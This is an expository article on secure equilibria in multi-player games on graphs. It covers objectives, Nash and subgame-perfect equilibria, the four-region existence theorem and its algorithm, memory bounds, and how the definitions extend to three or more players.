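# Secure equilibria and admissible strategy profiles in multi-player games on graphs

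## What is a game on a graph, and what does Nash equilibrium leave open?

A game on a graph models agents who interact without end. The players move a single token along the edges of a finite directed graph. Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge whenever the token is there. The infinite path that the token follows determines which players win and which lose. Computer scientists use these games to study programs that have no natural stopping point, such as controllers and communication protocols. Each player represents a component of the system or its environment, and a player's goal is the specification that her component has to meet.

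The earliest work was on games between two players with opposite goals. Ummels (2010), in *Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, dates it to 1969, when Büchi and Landweber solved a problem posed by Church. The problem is to take a required relation between an infinite input and an infinite output, and either build a circuit that produces the output letter by letter as the input arrives or prove that no circuit can. The circuit is one player, and whatever supplies its input is the other. When a system has more components, their goals are often not directly opposed. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of an electricity system, where the interests of the grid operator, the power companies and the consumers neither coincide nor completely conflict. The aim is then to find strategies that are stable together. The usual test of stability is Nash equilibrium, in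 which no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. This test is permissive, and secure equilibrium and admissibility are two ways of tightening or replacing it.

### Arenas, plays and strategies

An arena is a finite directed graph in which every vertex belongs to exactly one player and has at least one outgoing edge, so the token can always move. A sink is a vertex whose only outgoing edge leads back to itself. Sinks represent the end of an interaction, because a token that reaches one stays there. A play is an infinite path through the arena, and a history is a finite prefix of a play.

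A strategy for a player is a function that takes each history ending at one of her vertices and returns an edge out of that vertex. Her choice may therefore depend on everything that has happened so far. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current vertex. A finite-memory strategy is one that a machine with finitely many states can carry out, updating its state each time the token moves. Some goals need memory. For example, a player at a crossroads who has to visit both the left and right branches infinitely often cannot make the same choice every time, but one bit recording which way she went last is enough.

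A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. Once the starting vertex is fixed, a profile determines a single play, its outcome, because at each step exactly one player has a choice and her strategy settles it. (This assumes that players do not toss coins.)

### Objectives

A player's Boolean objective is a set of plays. Her payoff is 1 if the play is in her set and 0 otherwise. The payoff profile lists all players' payoffs in order, so in a two-player game (1,0) means that player 1 wins and player 2 loses. Objectives can overlap, so all players may win the same play, and it is also possible that none do.

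For examples, take a reservoir whose level can be Low, Medium, High or Flood, a cut-down version of the hydroelectric dam with which Brice introduces the subject. The standard types of objective are these:

- Reachability: the play visits a target set at least once. The level is Medium at some point.
- Safety: the play never leaves a safe set. The reservoir never floods.
- Büchi: the play visits a target set infinitely often. The level keeps coming back to Medium.
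- Co-Büchi: from some point on, the play stays inside a given set. After finitely many bad days the level is always Low or Medium.
- Parity: each vertex carries a number, and the least number that occurs infinitely often has to be even. If High and Flood carry 1, Medium 2 and Low 3, the player wins when High and Flood occur only finitely often and Medium recurs for ever.
- Muller: the set of vertices that occur infinitely often has to be one of the sets on a given list. If the list contains only {Low, Medium}, both levels must recur for ever and no other level may.

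All of these are omega-regular, which means that a finite automaton reading infinite words can recognise the winning plays. Every omega-regular objective can be reduced to a parity objective. Ummels describes the usual reduction, which runs a deterministic automaton alongside the game and records its state together with the position of the token. The original objective then becomes a parity condition on a larger arena.

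Büchi, co-Büchi, parity and Muller objectives are also prefix-independent, which means that adding or deleting a finite beginning never changes who wins. Reachability and safety objectives are not prefix-independent in general, since a single early visit can decide whether the objective is met. They become prefix-independent when the target or unsafe vertices are sinks, because a play that visits a sink stays there forever.

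The Borel objectives form a much wider class than the omega-regular objectives. They are the sets of plays that can be built from sets of the form "all plays that begin with this history" by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A reachability objective, for instance, is the union of the sets for all histories that end at the target. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński, in *Games with Secure Equilibria* (2005), place the omega-regular sets within the third level of the Borel hierarchy, so theorems about Borel objectives apply to every objective in the list above.

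### Determinacy and winning regions

A two-player game is zero-sum if player 2 wins exactly the plays that player 1 loses. In such a game, a strategy of player 1 is winning if she wins every play in which she follows it.

If player 1 has no winning strategy, then player 2 can defeat each of her strategies, but he may need a different reply to each one and so may not have a single strategy that defeats them all. In matching pennies, where two people reveal a coin simultaneously and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ, neither has a choice that is certain to win. Martin proved in 1975 that if the players take turns and the objective is Borel, then from each vertex, one of the two players has a winning strategy. Most existence results for games on graphs rely on this theorem, known as Borel determinacy. *An Optimal Value Iteration Algorithm for Parity Games* (2018)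 credits Emerson and Jutla with a stronger result for parity games, that the winner always has a memoryless winning strategy.

The winning region of a player is the set of vertices from which she can force her objective whatever the others do. With more than two players, the others are treated as a single opponent who wants her to lose. A coalition's winning region is defined in the same way. For a safety objective, a simple computation finds the winning region. It starts with the set of unsafe vertices and repeatedly adds every vertex where an opponent can move into the set, and every vertex of the player herself from which all edges lead into it. When no more vertices can be added, those outside the set form her winning region. In Brice's dam game, the environment moves at High and can choose Flood, so High is outside the operator's winning region, and the operator has to release water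 before the level gets there.

### Nash equilibrium, and why one always exists

A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise her payoff by changing only her own strategy. With Boolean objectives, a winning player cannot raise her payoff, so a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no losing player could win by changing only her own strategy.

The classical existence theorems do not apply directly. Nash's theorem of 1950 concerns games with finitely many strategies and requires that players can randomise. Kuhn's backward induction finds an equilibrium without randomisation in a finite game tree, but it starts from the last move, which an infinite play does not have. *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019) credits Mertens and Neyman with seeing that Martin's determinacy theorem does yield equilibria in turn-based games with Borel payoffs, and that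 these are exact when the payoffs take finitely many values. The argument for Boolean objectives is short enough to give in full.

After any history from a fixed starting vertex, we can treat the rest of the game as a zero-sum game between any one player and the coalition of all the others. By Martin's theorem, either that player can force a win or the coalition can force her to lose.

Suppose each player moves as she likes until she can force a win, and from then on follows one winning strategy. Any player who can force a win at some point along the resulting play then wins it, since her strategy works whatever the others do. So a player who loses could never force a win during the play, and at every history along it the coalition of the other players could have forced her to lose.

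In the equilibrium, every player follows this play. If one player leaves it, the others can tell who it was because each vertex has one owner. They then switch permanently to a coalition strategy that makes her lose from the history at which she left. No player can gain by leaving, because those who win on this play cannot do better and those who lose would still lose. Ummels calls these threat strategies and notes that they come from the theory of repeated games.

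The choice of the play matters. Ummels found a gap in a 2004 proof that took any profile of optimal strategies and added threats. In his counterexample, player 1 either ends the game with payoffs (0,0) or passes the token to player 2, who ends it with (1,0) or (1,1). Player 2 cannot force a win from the start, because player 1 might end the game at once. All her strategies therefore guarantee her only 0 and count as optimal, including the one that chooses (1,0). But no Nash equilibrium has payoffs (1,0), because player 2 could choose (1,1) instead and win. The rule above excludes this play because it requires player 2 to win once she can force a win.

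The same reasoning shows which plays are outcomes of Nash equilibria. When the objectives are prefix-independent, a play is the outcome of some equilibrium exactly when it never enters the winning region of a player who loses it. A losing player could deviate and win if the play entered her winning region. As long as it stays outside, the other players can make her lose even if she deviates. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) calls the vertices from which the others can make a given player lose her "punishment region". Once the winners and losers are fixed, finding an equilibrium amounts to finding a path with that result that stays in the punishment region of every loser.

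Since some equilibrium always exists, the computational problem is to decide whether there is one in which given players win and, possibly, given others lose. This is called the constrained existence problem. Its difficulty is usually described using standard classes of yes-or-no problems. An algorithm can solve problems in P in polynomial time, and problems in PSPACE with a polynomial amount of memory. For problems in NP, it can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, and for problems in co-NP, a proof of a "no" answer. A problem is complete for a class if it is one of the hardest problems in that class. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) summarises the results for Nash equilibria without randomisation in which given players have to win: the problem is NP-complete for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives, and solvable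 in polynomial time for Büchi objectives.

Finite-memory strategies are enough for a Nash equilibrium when the objectives are omega-regular. Le Roux and Pauly (2016), in *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games*, show more generally that, under some conditions, if finite memory suffices to win the two-player zero-sum versions of a class of games, the multi-player versions also have finite-memory equilibria. Memoryless strategies can fail even with very simple goals. Alluwaym and colleagues give an example with six players in a circle, each passing the token to a neighbour. Three players, in alternate positions, want the token to leave their own neighbourhood eventually, and the other three want it never to leave theirs. No memoryless profile without randomisation is a Nash equilibrium from all six starting positions at once. If the players may randomise, such a memoryless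 equilibrium exists, and the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one.

### Subgames and credible threats

The punishment argument does not require that the punishers would want to punish. Brice illustrates this with a document that two people, Adélaïde and Barthélémy, may sign one after the other. Both earn money if both sign, and neither earns anything otherwise. Both signing is a Nash equilibrium. So is the profile in which neither would ever sign, because neither can gain by signing alone. But if Adélaïde did sign, Barthélémy would be turning down money by refusing, so his refusal is a non-credible threat.

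In 1965, Selten addressed this problem with subgame-perfect equilibria. The subgame after a history is the game that remains, and a player wins it if the history followed by the continuation is in her original objective. A profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, including those the profile never produces, the remaining strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the subgame. The profile with two signatures meets this condition, but the one in which nobody signs fails it because its remaining strategies are not a Nash equilibrium once Adélaïde has signed. Like Nash equilibria, subgame-perfect equilibria always exist in these games with omega-regular objectives.

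### The two-step game

Chatterjee and colleagues use a small game to show a problem with Nash equilibrium that can arise even without threats. At s0, player 1 moves the token to s1 or s2. At s1, player 2 moves it to s3 or s4. The vertices s2, s3 and s4 are sinks. Player 1 wants to reach s4, and player 2 wants to reach either s3 or s4. Each player has two strategies, so there are four strategy profiles.

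| Player 1 at s0 | Player 2 at s1 | Token ends at | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to s1 | to s3 | s3 | (0,1) | yes |
| to s1 | to s4 | s4 | (1,1) | yes |
| to s2 | to s3 | s2 | (0,0) | yes |
| to s2 | to s4 | s2 | (0,0) | no |

In the first profile, player 1 loses, but moving to s2 would not help her. In the second, both players win. In the third, player 1 would still lose by moving to s1, because player 2 would send the token to s3, and player 2 cannot change the outcome because the token never reaches her. The fourth is not an equilibrium, because player 2 would choose s4, so player 1 gains by moving to s1 instead of s2. Chatterjee and colleagues mistakenly write that all four profiles are equilibria. The mistake is easy to make because the third and fourth profiles have the same outcome and differ only in player 2's choice at a vertex the token never visits.

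In the second profile, both players win and neither can gain by deviating, but player 2 could switch from s4 to s3 and make player 1 lose while still winning herself. In the first profile, player 1 already loses, and she could make player 2 lose too by moving to s2. Nash equilibrium allows both profiles because it requires only that no player can raise her own payoff by deviating. Subgame perfection does not rule out these profiles either. Player 2 wins at s1 whichever way she moves, so both of her choices are equilibria of the subgame there, and all three Nash equilibria are subgame-perfect.

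Whether this is a defect depends on what the players represent. If they are people with no interest in one another, one may hope that player 2 chooses s4. If player 1 is a program that must work correctly with a component written by somebody else, it is risky to rely on that component to choose in player 1's favor when its own payoff is the same either way. Secure equilibrium addresses this by giving each player a second aim, which is to lower the other's payoff whenever she can do so without lowering her own.

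### The stopping game

In the other running example, the play starts at v1 and can go on forever. At v1, player 1 either stops, which sends the token to the sink t1 with payoffs (1,1), or continues to v2. At v2, player 2 either stops, which sends the token to the sink t2 with payoffs (0,0), or returns it to v1. If neither player ever stops, the payoffs are (1,0). Player 1 has a safety objective, to avoid t2, and player 2 has a reachability objective, to reach t1.

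Player 1's winning region is {v1, t1}, since she can stop at v1, while at v2 player 2 can make her lose. Player 2's winning region is {t1}, because she can never make player 1 stop. The test for equilibrium outcomes applies because the vertices that decide the game are sinks. A play that ends at t2 fails the test, since player 1 loses after visiting v1, where she could have secured a win. The endless play passes because player 2 loses but could never have forced a win. Any play that ends at t1 passes because nobody loses. The possible payoff profiles of a Nash equilibrium from v1 are therefore (1,1) and (1,0).

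Consider the profile in which player 1 stops whenever the token is at v1 and player 2 stops whenever it is at v2. The token goes straight to t1 and both players win. Since neither can do better, the profile is a Nash equilibrium, and it would be one whatever player 2 planned to do at v2. Her threat to stop there still matters, because it gives player 1 a reason to stop at v1. If she always returned the token, player 1 could keep it moving for ever and still win, while player 2 lost. If she stops at v2, player 1 loses as well.

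If the token reached v2, player 2 would do better not to carry out this threat. Stopping there gives her 0, whereas returning the token to v1 gives her 1, because player 1 stops at v1 under this profile. The strategies that remain after the history v1, v2 are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, so the profile is not subgame-perfect. Player 2's strategy is also open to an objection that doesn't depend on what player 1's strategy is. Stopping at v2 never wins, whereas returning the token wins against some strategies of player 1 and does no worse against the rest. Admissibility rules out any strategy that another strategy of the same player dominates in this way. For this reason, *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas, 2013) presents it as an alternative to Nash equilibrium that is free of non-credible threats.

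## What is a secure equilibrium, and does one always exist for two players?

In the two-step game, whenever somebody wins in a Nash equilibrium, one player could make the other lose without lowering her own payoff. Chatterjee and colleagues proposed secure equilibria, which exclude such profiles, at a conference in 2004 and published the journal version in 2006. As in a Nash equilibrium, no player wants to deviate on her own, but the players' preferences are different. Each player first maximises her own payoff and then, among outcomes that give her the same payoff, prefers those in which the other player gets less.

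### The order on payoff profiles

Player 1 prefers a payoff profile (v1′, v2′) to (v1, v2) if v1′ > v1, or if v1′ = v1 and v2′ < v2. Player 2's preference is the mirror image. Such an order is lexicographic: as with words in a dictionary, the second criterion matters only when the first one ties. Boolean payoffs leave just four profiles, which the players rank like this:

| | Worst | Third | Second | Best |
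|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (0,1) | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) |
| Player 2 | (1,0) | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,1) |

A secure equilibrium is a strategy profile from which neither player can reach a payoff profile she ranks higher by changing only her own strategy. Both players rank (1,1) above (0,0), so the game is not zero-sum, even though each player's best outcome is the other's worst.

With Boolean payoffs, the same ranking can be expressed by giving player 1 the payoff 2v1 − v2 and player 2 the payoff 2v2 − v1. The secure equilibria of the original game are then exactly the Nash equilibria of the game with these new payoffs. Since the new payoffs take only finitely many values, the result of Mertens and Neyman mentioned earlier implies that a secure equilibrium exists. The theorem below also establishes who wins in a secure equilibrium and whether one is best for both players. Chatterjee,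 Henzinger and Jurdziński point out that no single recoding of this kind works for all games with real-valued payoffs, because the weight on the opponent's payoff would have to be arbitrarily small.

### An equivalent definition

The name comes from a second definition. A profile is secure if every deviation that lowers the other player's payoff also lowers the deviator's own. A secure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that is secure.

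To see that the definitions agree, suppose first that player 1 can deviate to get a payoff profile she ranks higher. If her own payoff rises, the original strategy profile is not a Nash equilibrium. If her payoff stays the same, player 2's must fall, so the original strategy profile is not secure.

For the other direction, if a profile is not a Nash equilibrium, some player can raise her own payoff, and she ranks the result higher whatever happens to her opponent's payoff. If the profile is a Nash equilibrium but not secure, some player can lower her opponent's payoff without lowering her own. Her own payoff cannot rise, because the profile is a Nash equilibrium, so it stays the same while her opponent's falls, and she ranks the result higher.

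Neither half of the definition implies the other. In the two-step game, if player 1 moves to s1 and player 2 moves to s4, the profile is a Nash equilibrium but not secure. If player 1 moves to s2 and player 2 plans to move to s4, both players lose, so neither can hurt the other, but the profile is not a Nash equilibrium because player 1 could win by moving to s1.

### Why assume a hostile opponent?

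The motivation for secure equilibria comes from verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification. Let player 1 be a component and player 2 its environment. The classical approach treats the game as zero-sum and requires a proof that the component works whatever the environment does. But the environment usually consists of other components, each with its own specification, such as keeping some condition on its variables true. It can then be enough to prove that player 1 meets her specification as long as player 2 does not violate her own specification. Chatterjee and colleagues wrote in 2004 that such a proof "often" suffices, but changed this to "sometimes" in the abstract of the 2006 version.

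Nash equilibrium does not provide the proof. In a talk on this work, *Secure Equilibria and Assume-guarantee Synthesis*, Chatterjee called it too weak for verifying several processes together. In *Complexity of the Existence of Constrained Secure Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, Mizuno, Takata and Seki (2025) object to it because, as in the two-step game, one component may harm another without making itself worse off.

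### Strongly winning and retaliating strategies

The existence proof uses two kinds of strategy. A strategy of player 1 is strongly winning if every play in which she follows it has payoffs (1,0), the outcome she ranks best. A strategy of hers is retaliating if no play in which she follows it has payoffs (0,1), the outcome she ranks worst, so player 2 wins only when she does too. A retaliating strategy doesn't guarantee that she wins, since it also allows (0,0). The definitions for player 2 are symmetric.

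Player 2's strongly winning strategies force (0,1), and player 1's retaliating strategies prevent it. This lets determinacy do most of the work.

For each starting vertex, there is a zero-sum game in which player 2 tries to bring about the payoffs (0,1) and player 1 tries to prevent them. The plays with these payoffs are those in player 2's objective and outside player 1's. If both objectives are Borel, so is this set, and by Martin's theorem either player 2 has a strongly winning strategy or player 1 has a retaliating one. The same holds with the players exchanged. The two players cannot both have strongly winning strategies, because no play has both payoffs (1,0) and payoffs (0,1). So either exactly one player has a strongly winning strategy, or both players have retaliating strategies.

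### The four regions

If player 1 has a strongly winning strategy from a vertex, pairing it with any strategy of player 2 gives payoffs (1,0). Player 1 cannot do better and player 2 cannot change the payoffs, so the profile is a secure equilibrium. No secure equilibrium from this vertex can have other payoffs, because player 1 would switch to her strongly winning strategy. The vertices where player 1 has such a strategy form region (1,0), and those where player 2 has one form region (0,1).

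Suppose instead that both players have retaliating strategies. If both use one, (0,1) and (1,0) are impossible, so either both players win or both lose. If some pair of retaliating strategies makes both win, the vertex belongs to region (1,1), and that pair is a secure equilibrium, because player 1 prefers only (1,0) to (1,1), and player 2's retaliating strategy rules out (1,0). The same argument applies to player 2 with the roles reversed.

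The remaining vertices form region (0,0). Both players have retaliating strategies there, but no pair of them makes both players win. Not every pair of retaliating strategies is an equilibrium. In the two-step game, "move to s2" and "move to s4" are both retaliating strategies, but player 1 would gain by moving to s1 instead. The proof therefore needs a more careful choice of strategies.

Neither player can force a win from a vertex in region (0,0). If player 1 had a winning strategy, it would be retaliating, since she would never lose. She would win against any retaliating strategy of player 2, so player 2 would have to win as well, which would put the vertex in region (1,1). By determinacy, each player therefore has a strategy that makes the other lose. If both use these strategies, the payoffs are (0,0). Neither player can win by deviating, and neither can make the other worse off, since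 both already lose. This profile is therefore a secure equilibrium.

Every vertex belongs to exactly one of the four regions, and a secure equilibrium exists in each region. In a zero-sum game, exactly one player wins every play, so regions (1,1) and (0,0) are empty and the theorem reduces to ordinary determinacy.

### Why the best payoff profile is unique

A vertex can have several secure equilibria, so we still need to check which payoffs they can have. In a secure equilibrium with payoffs (1,0), player 2 cannot win by deviating. She cannot make player 1 lose either, because that deviation would not lower her own payoff, and a secure equilibrium rules out such deviations. Player 1's strategy is therefore strongly winning, and the vertex lies in region (1,0). In a secure equilibrium with payoffs (1,1), neither player can win alone by deviating, so both strategies are retaliating and the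 vertex lies in region (1,1).

Therefore, in regions (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), every secure equilibrium has the payoffs that the region is named after. Region (1,1) can also have secure equilibria with payoffs (0,0), exactly where neither player can force a win on her own, by the argument used for region (0,0). Both players prefer (1,1), so every vertex has one secure payoff profile that is at least as good for both players as any other. Chatterjee and colleagues call it the maximal secure equilibrium payoff profile.

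Nash equilibria do not have this property. In one example game, player 1 repeatedly makes a request of player 2. At vertex p, player 1 either asks, which sends the token to q, or quits, which sends it to a sink. At q, player 2 either grants the request, which sends the token to another sink, or returns it to p. Player 1 wins if player 2 grants the request, and player 2 wins if player 1 quits. In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 always asks and player 2 grants, with payoffs (1,0). In another, player 2 never grants and player 1 quits, with payoffs (0,1), so neither equilibrium is better for both players. The only secure payoff profile at p is (0,0), because each player can keep the token moving forever and so prevent the other from winning.

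Whether a secure equilibrium is unique also depends on the structure of the game. For example, two players might choose at the same time and receive (2,1) if both pick the first option, (1,2) if both pick the second, and (0,0) otherwise. Both matching choices are then secure equilibria, and each player prefers a different one.

### The algorithm

The theorem leads to a short procedure for finding the regions:

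1. Compute the vertices from which player 1 can force "player 1 wins and player 2 loses". This is region (1,0).
2. Compute region (0,1) in the same way, with the players exchanged.
3. Remove both regions from the arena. In what remains, find the vertices from which some infinite path satisfies both objectives. They form region (1,1).
4. The vertices left over form region (0,0).

Steps 1 and 2 each solve a zero-sum game. Step 3 only looks for a path, as if one player moved the token at every vertex.

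For prefix-independent objectives, the correctness of step 3 has a short proof. If the path of a (1,1) equilibrium entered region (1,0), player 1 would switch there to a strongly winning strategy and get an outcome she prefers. So the path must avoid this region and, by symmetry, the other removed region. Conversely, suppose a path avoids both regions and both players win on it. Then each player has a retaliating strategy at every vertex of the path. The players follow the path, and if one of them leaves it, the other starts a retaliating strategy from the vertex where this happened. The deviator can then win only if the other player wins too.

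Chatterjee and colleagues state the procedure for all Borel objectives, but it fails for some of them. Suppose there are two vertices, s and t, where the only edge from s leads to t, and t is a sink. Player 1 wants to visit s and player 2 wants to visit t. From s, both players win. A game that starts at t never visits s, so t lies in region (0,1) and step 2 removes it. No infinite path from s remains, so step 4 wrongly puts s in region (0,0). The four-region theorem still holds here; the procedure fails only because it treats t as a new start and ignores the earlier visit to s. One repair is to have each vertex also record which targets the token has already visited, which enlarges the arena. In *Doomsday Equilibria for Omega-Regular Games*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013) study a notion that for two players coincides with secure equilibria in which both win. They prove the method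 correct for prefix-independent objectives and give separate procedures for reachability and safety.

For parity objectives, Chatterjee and colleagues give a running time of O((nd)^(2d)), where n is the number of vertices and edges and d is the larger of the two players' numbers of priorities. This is polynomial for any fixed d.

### Two worked examples

The targets in the two-step game are sinks, so the procedure applies without changes. Player 1 cannot win strongly from any state, because her only target, s4, is also a target for player 2. Player 2 wins strongly from s3, and from s1, where she can move to s3. She does not win strongly from s0, because player 1 can move to s2. Removing s1 and s3 leaves s0, s2 and s4. The only remaining edge from s0 goes to s2, where both players lose, so s0 is in region (0,0).

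Checking the four profiles gives the same answer. As already noted, player 1 prefers to deviate from the (0,1) profile by moving to s2, player 2 prefers to deviate from the (1,1) profile by moving to s3, and one of the two (0,0) profiles is not a Nash equilibrium. In the other (0,0) profile, player 1 moves to s2 and player 2 plans to move to s3. Player 1 could deviate only to (0,1), which she ranks lower, and player 2 cannot affect the play, so this profile is the only secure equilibrium.

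Chatterjee and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their printed explanation assigns player 2's deviation to the (0,1) profile and player 1's to the (1,1) profile.

In their other example, two players win together because each can punish the other. The graph has a main cycle through a, b, c, d and back to a, and a sink x. Player 2 moves the token from a to b or x. Player 1 moves it from b to c, a or x. From c the token always goes to d, and player 2 then moves it to a or b. Player 1 wants the token to visit a infinitely often, and player 2 wants it to visit c infinitely often.

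Neither player can force a win from any vertex, since the other can always send the token to x before it completes another round of the cycle. So neither has a strongly winning strategy, and steps 1 and 2 remove nothing. The cycle satisfies both objectives, so a, b, c and d are in region (1,1), while x alone forms region (0,0). Player 1 could try to win and make player 2 lose by shuttling the token between a and b, but player 2 can respond by moving from a to x. If player 2 takes the short cut from d to b every time, the play keeps visiting c but stops visiting a, and player 1 can respond by moving from b to x.

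From a, all four payoff profiles are possible in a Nash equilibrium. In one with payoffs (1,0), player 2 always moves from a to b and player 1 always moves straight back. Player 2 cannot win against this strategy, so she gains nothing by deviating, but she could move to x and make player 1 lose too. Only (1,1) and (0,0) are possible in a secure equilibrium.

A classical zero-sum proof that both components are correct needs a winning strategy for each, and in this example neither has one. Chatterjee and colleagues instead require two weaker proofs, one that the starting vertex lies in region (1,0) or (1,1), and one that it lies in region (0,1) or (1,1). Together these put it in region (1,1). If a player has a winning strategy, her weaker condition also holds, so the new method covers every case that the old one did.

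### How much the players have to remember

A winner in a zero-sum parity game never needs memory, but a player who wants to win strongly may need it even for simple objectives. She must satisfy her own objective and make her opponent's fail, and she may have to visit different places to do so. Suppose player 1 repeatedly chooses between going left and right at a crossroads, returning each time. She wants to stop going right eventually, and player 2 wants her never to go right. Player 1 can win strongly by going right once and left ever after. A memoryless strategy can't do this because it makes the same choice at every visit.

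Chatterjee and colleagues analyze every combination of the common objectives. The entries below show whether player 1 may need memory for a strongly winning strategy.

| Player 1's objective | Player 2: reachability | Player 2: Büchi | Player 2: co-Büchi | Player 2: parity | Player 2: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | no | no | no | no | no |
| Co-Büchi | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Büchi | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
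| Parity | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reachability | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

For equilibria in which both players win, the relevant strategies are retaliating strategies that can be part of such an equilibrium. According to the same paper, player 1 needs no memory if she has a safety objective or if player 2 has a reachability objective, but may need it in every other combination. For example, she needs memory in the asking game if we change player 2's goal so that she only wants player 1 never to quit. Player 1 should then ask once and quit if player 2 returns the token. If she always asks, player 2 can return the token forever and win while player 1 loses. If she always quits, both lose.

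The entries for safety objectives need the assumption that the token can't return from an unsafe vertex to a safe one. Suppose player 1 can either pass the token to player 2 or drop it into a sink, and player 2 can return it either directly or through a vertex u. Player 1 wants to avoid both u and the sink, and player 2 wants the token to keep returning to player 1. Player 1 should pass the token until player 2 uses u, and then drop it, which requires remembering whether the token has been at u. If she always passes it, player 2 can go through u every time and the token will still keep returning to player 1.

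Players need memory because they have to cooperate and threaten at the same time. If player 1's retaliating strategy does not have to win, it only needs to ensure that player 1 wins or player 2 loses. With parity objectives, this is a Rabin objective, which is given by a list of pairs of vertex sets and requires that, for at least one pair, the play visits the first set finitely often and the second infinitely often. *A Survey of Stochastic Omega-Regular Games* credits Emerson and Jutla with the proof that memoryless strategies suffice for Rabin objectives. In the cyclic example, player 2 can retaliate without memory by moving from a to x at once, but then both players lose. To win as well, she needs one bit of memory to record whether the token has visited c since it was last at a. She moves from a to b if it has or if the play has just begun, and otherwise to x.

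*Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* (Bruyère, Meunier and Raskin, 2014) gives an explicit bound on the memory needed for a secure equilibrium in games with numerical payoffs. Applied to payoffs of 0 and 1, the bound implies that if both players have Büchi objectives, or both have co-Büchi objectives, some secure equilibrium needs at most |V| + 2 memory states, where |V| is the number of vertices.

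### Is this rationality or spite?

Both players could win in the two-step game, but both lose in its only secure equilibrium. One could reasonably object that players who would rather lose together than let the other win alone are spiteful rather than rational. A player's own objective gives her no reason to break ties this way.

Chatterjee and colleagues consider the opposite rule, under which each player helps the other whenever this doesn't lower her own payoff. This rule works well in the two-step game, where player 2 would choose s4 and both would win. In the asking game, though, it allows both the equilibrium with payoffs (1,0) and the one with payoffs (0,1), and gives no way to choose between them. The hostile rule gives a unique answer there only because it discards every outcome in which somebody wins, so uniqueness alone is weak evidence that the hostile rule is the right one.

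Their better argument is that a secure equilibrium is a self-enforcing contract. If one player keeps to it, the other cannot make her worse off without also becoming worse off. *Computer aided synthesis* (2017) likewise describes it as a contract that strengthens cooperation. In the cyclic example, both players go round the cycle purely out of self-interest, and neither needs to trust the other's goodwill. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) defends the same assumption for security protocols, whose participants it takes to be malicious but rational. It contrasts this assumption with an earlier, "optimistic" account of rational exchange, in which nobody deviates merely to hurt someone else.

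On this reading, the second aim is a worst-case assumption about components written by somebody else, not a claim about anybody's character. The argument seems right for programs and protocols, but much less convincing for people's behavior. Even for programs, the contract covers only deviations that leave the deviator no worse off, so it doesn't protect against mistakes. If player 2's component moves from d to b once by accident, a strict player 1 sends the token to x and both fail for good. She could forgive a fixed number of such slips before retaliating, but not an unlimited number.

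A designer can also use a bad verdict to work out what to change. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues describe a house sale in which Alice first decides whether to transfer the house and Bob then decides whether to pay. If she transfers it, he can keep both the house and the money, so in the only secure equilibrium she keeps the house and he does not pay. They add a final step at which Alice can confirm the exchange or cancel it, in practice through a trusted third party. Now Bob gets nothing if he withholds payment, and Alice gains nothing by cancelling once he has paid. The sale therefore goes through in a secure equilibrium, even though both players are as hostile as before.

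## How is secure equilibrium extended to three or more players, and does it still exist?

With three players, unlike with two, a deviation that does not lower the deviator's own payoff can hurt one opponent and help another. We have to decide whether a secure equilibrium should rule out such deviations. If it does, some very simple games have no secure equilibrium. The weaker definition, which permits them, guarantees that one exists for Boolean Borel objectives but protects the players less.

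### Three versions of the definition

Call a deviation from a Nash equilibrium free if it leaves the deviator's own payoff unchanged. De Pril, Flesch and colleagues (2014), in *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information*, distinguish three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

- In a strongly secure equilibrium, no free deviation lowers any other player's payoff.
- In a sum-secure equilibrium, no free deviation lowers the sum of the other players' payoffs. With Boolean payoffs, this sum is the number of other players who win.
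- In a secure equilibrium, every free deviation that lowers one player's payoff raises another's.

Every strongly secure equilibrium is sum-secure, because a sum can't fall if none of its terms does. Every sum-secure equilibrium is secure, because a deviation that hurts somebody and helps nobody lowers the sum. With two players there is only one other payoff, so the three conditions coincide.

Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose that in a four-player game only player 1 has a choice, between the payoffs (1,1,1,0) and (1,0,0,1). Both choices are Nash equilibria, since she wins either way. Switching from (1,1,1,0) would hurt players 2 and 3 and help player 4. This profile is secure because player 4 would gain, but it is not sum-secure, because the number of winners among the others would fall from two to one. Switching from (1,0,0,1) would hurt player 4 and help players 2 and 3, so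 that profile is sum-secure but not strongly secure.

With Boolean payoffs, secure and sum-secure equilibria can differ only in games with at least four players. In a three-player game, a deviator can affect only two others. If she hurts one and helps the other, the sum of their payoffs stays the same, and if she hurts one without helping the other, the profile is not secure.

We can also define secure equilibrium through preferences, as in the two-player case. A player still puts her own payoff first. If it is the same in two payoff profiles, she prefers the one that is worse for at least one other player and better for none. With three players, this order does not rank every pair of profiles. Among the profiles in which player 1 wins, she likes (1,0,0) best and (1,1,1) least, but she ranks neither (1,1,0) nor (1,0,1) above the other.

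### The original definition and its supposed equivalent

Chatterjee and colleagues extended secure equilibrium to any number of players. Their definition requires a Nash equilibrium with strong security, meaning that no player can hurt any other without lowering her own payoff. De Pril and colleagues found that this definition is not equivalent to the one based on preferences, although Chatterjee and colleagues had stated that it was.

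One direction of the equivalence holds, since every strongly secure equilibrium is secure. The other fails at a step of the two-player argument which relies on a player always preferring an outcome that hurts her opponent without lowering her own payoff. With a third player present, she prefers it only if the third player does not gain. Chatterjee and colleagues give no separate proof for more than two players and describe the result as similar to the earlier one.

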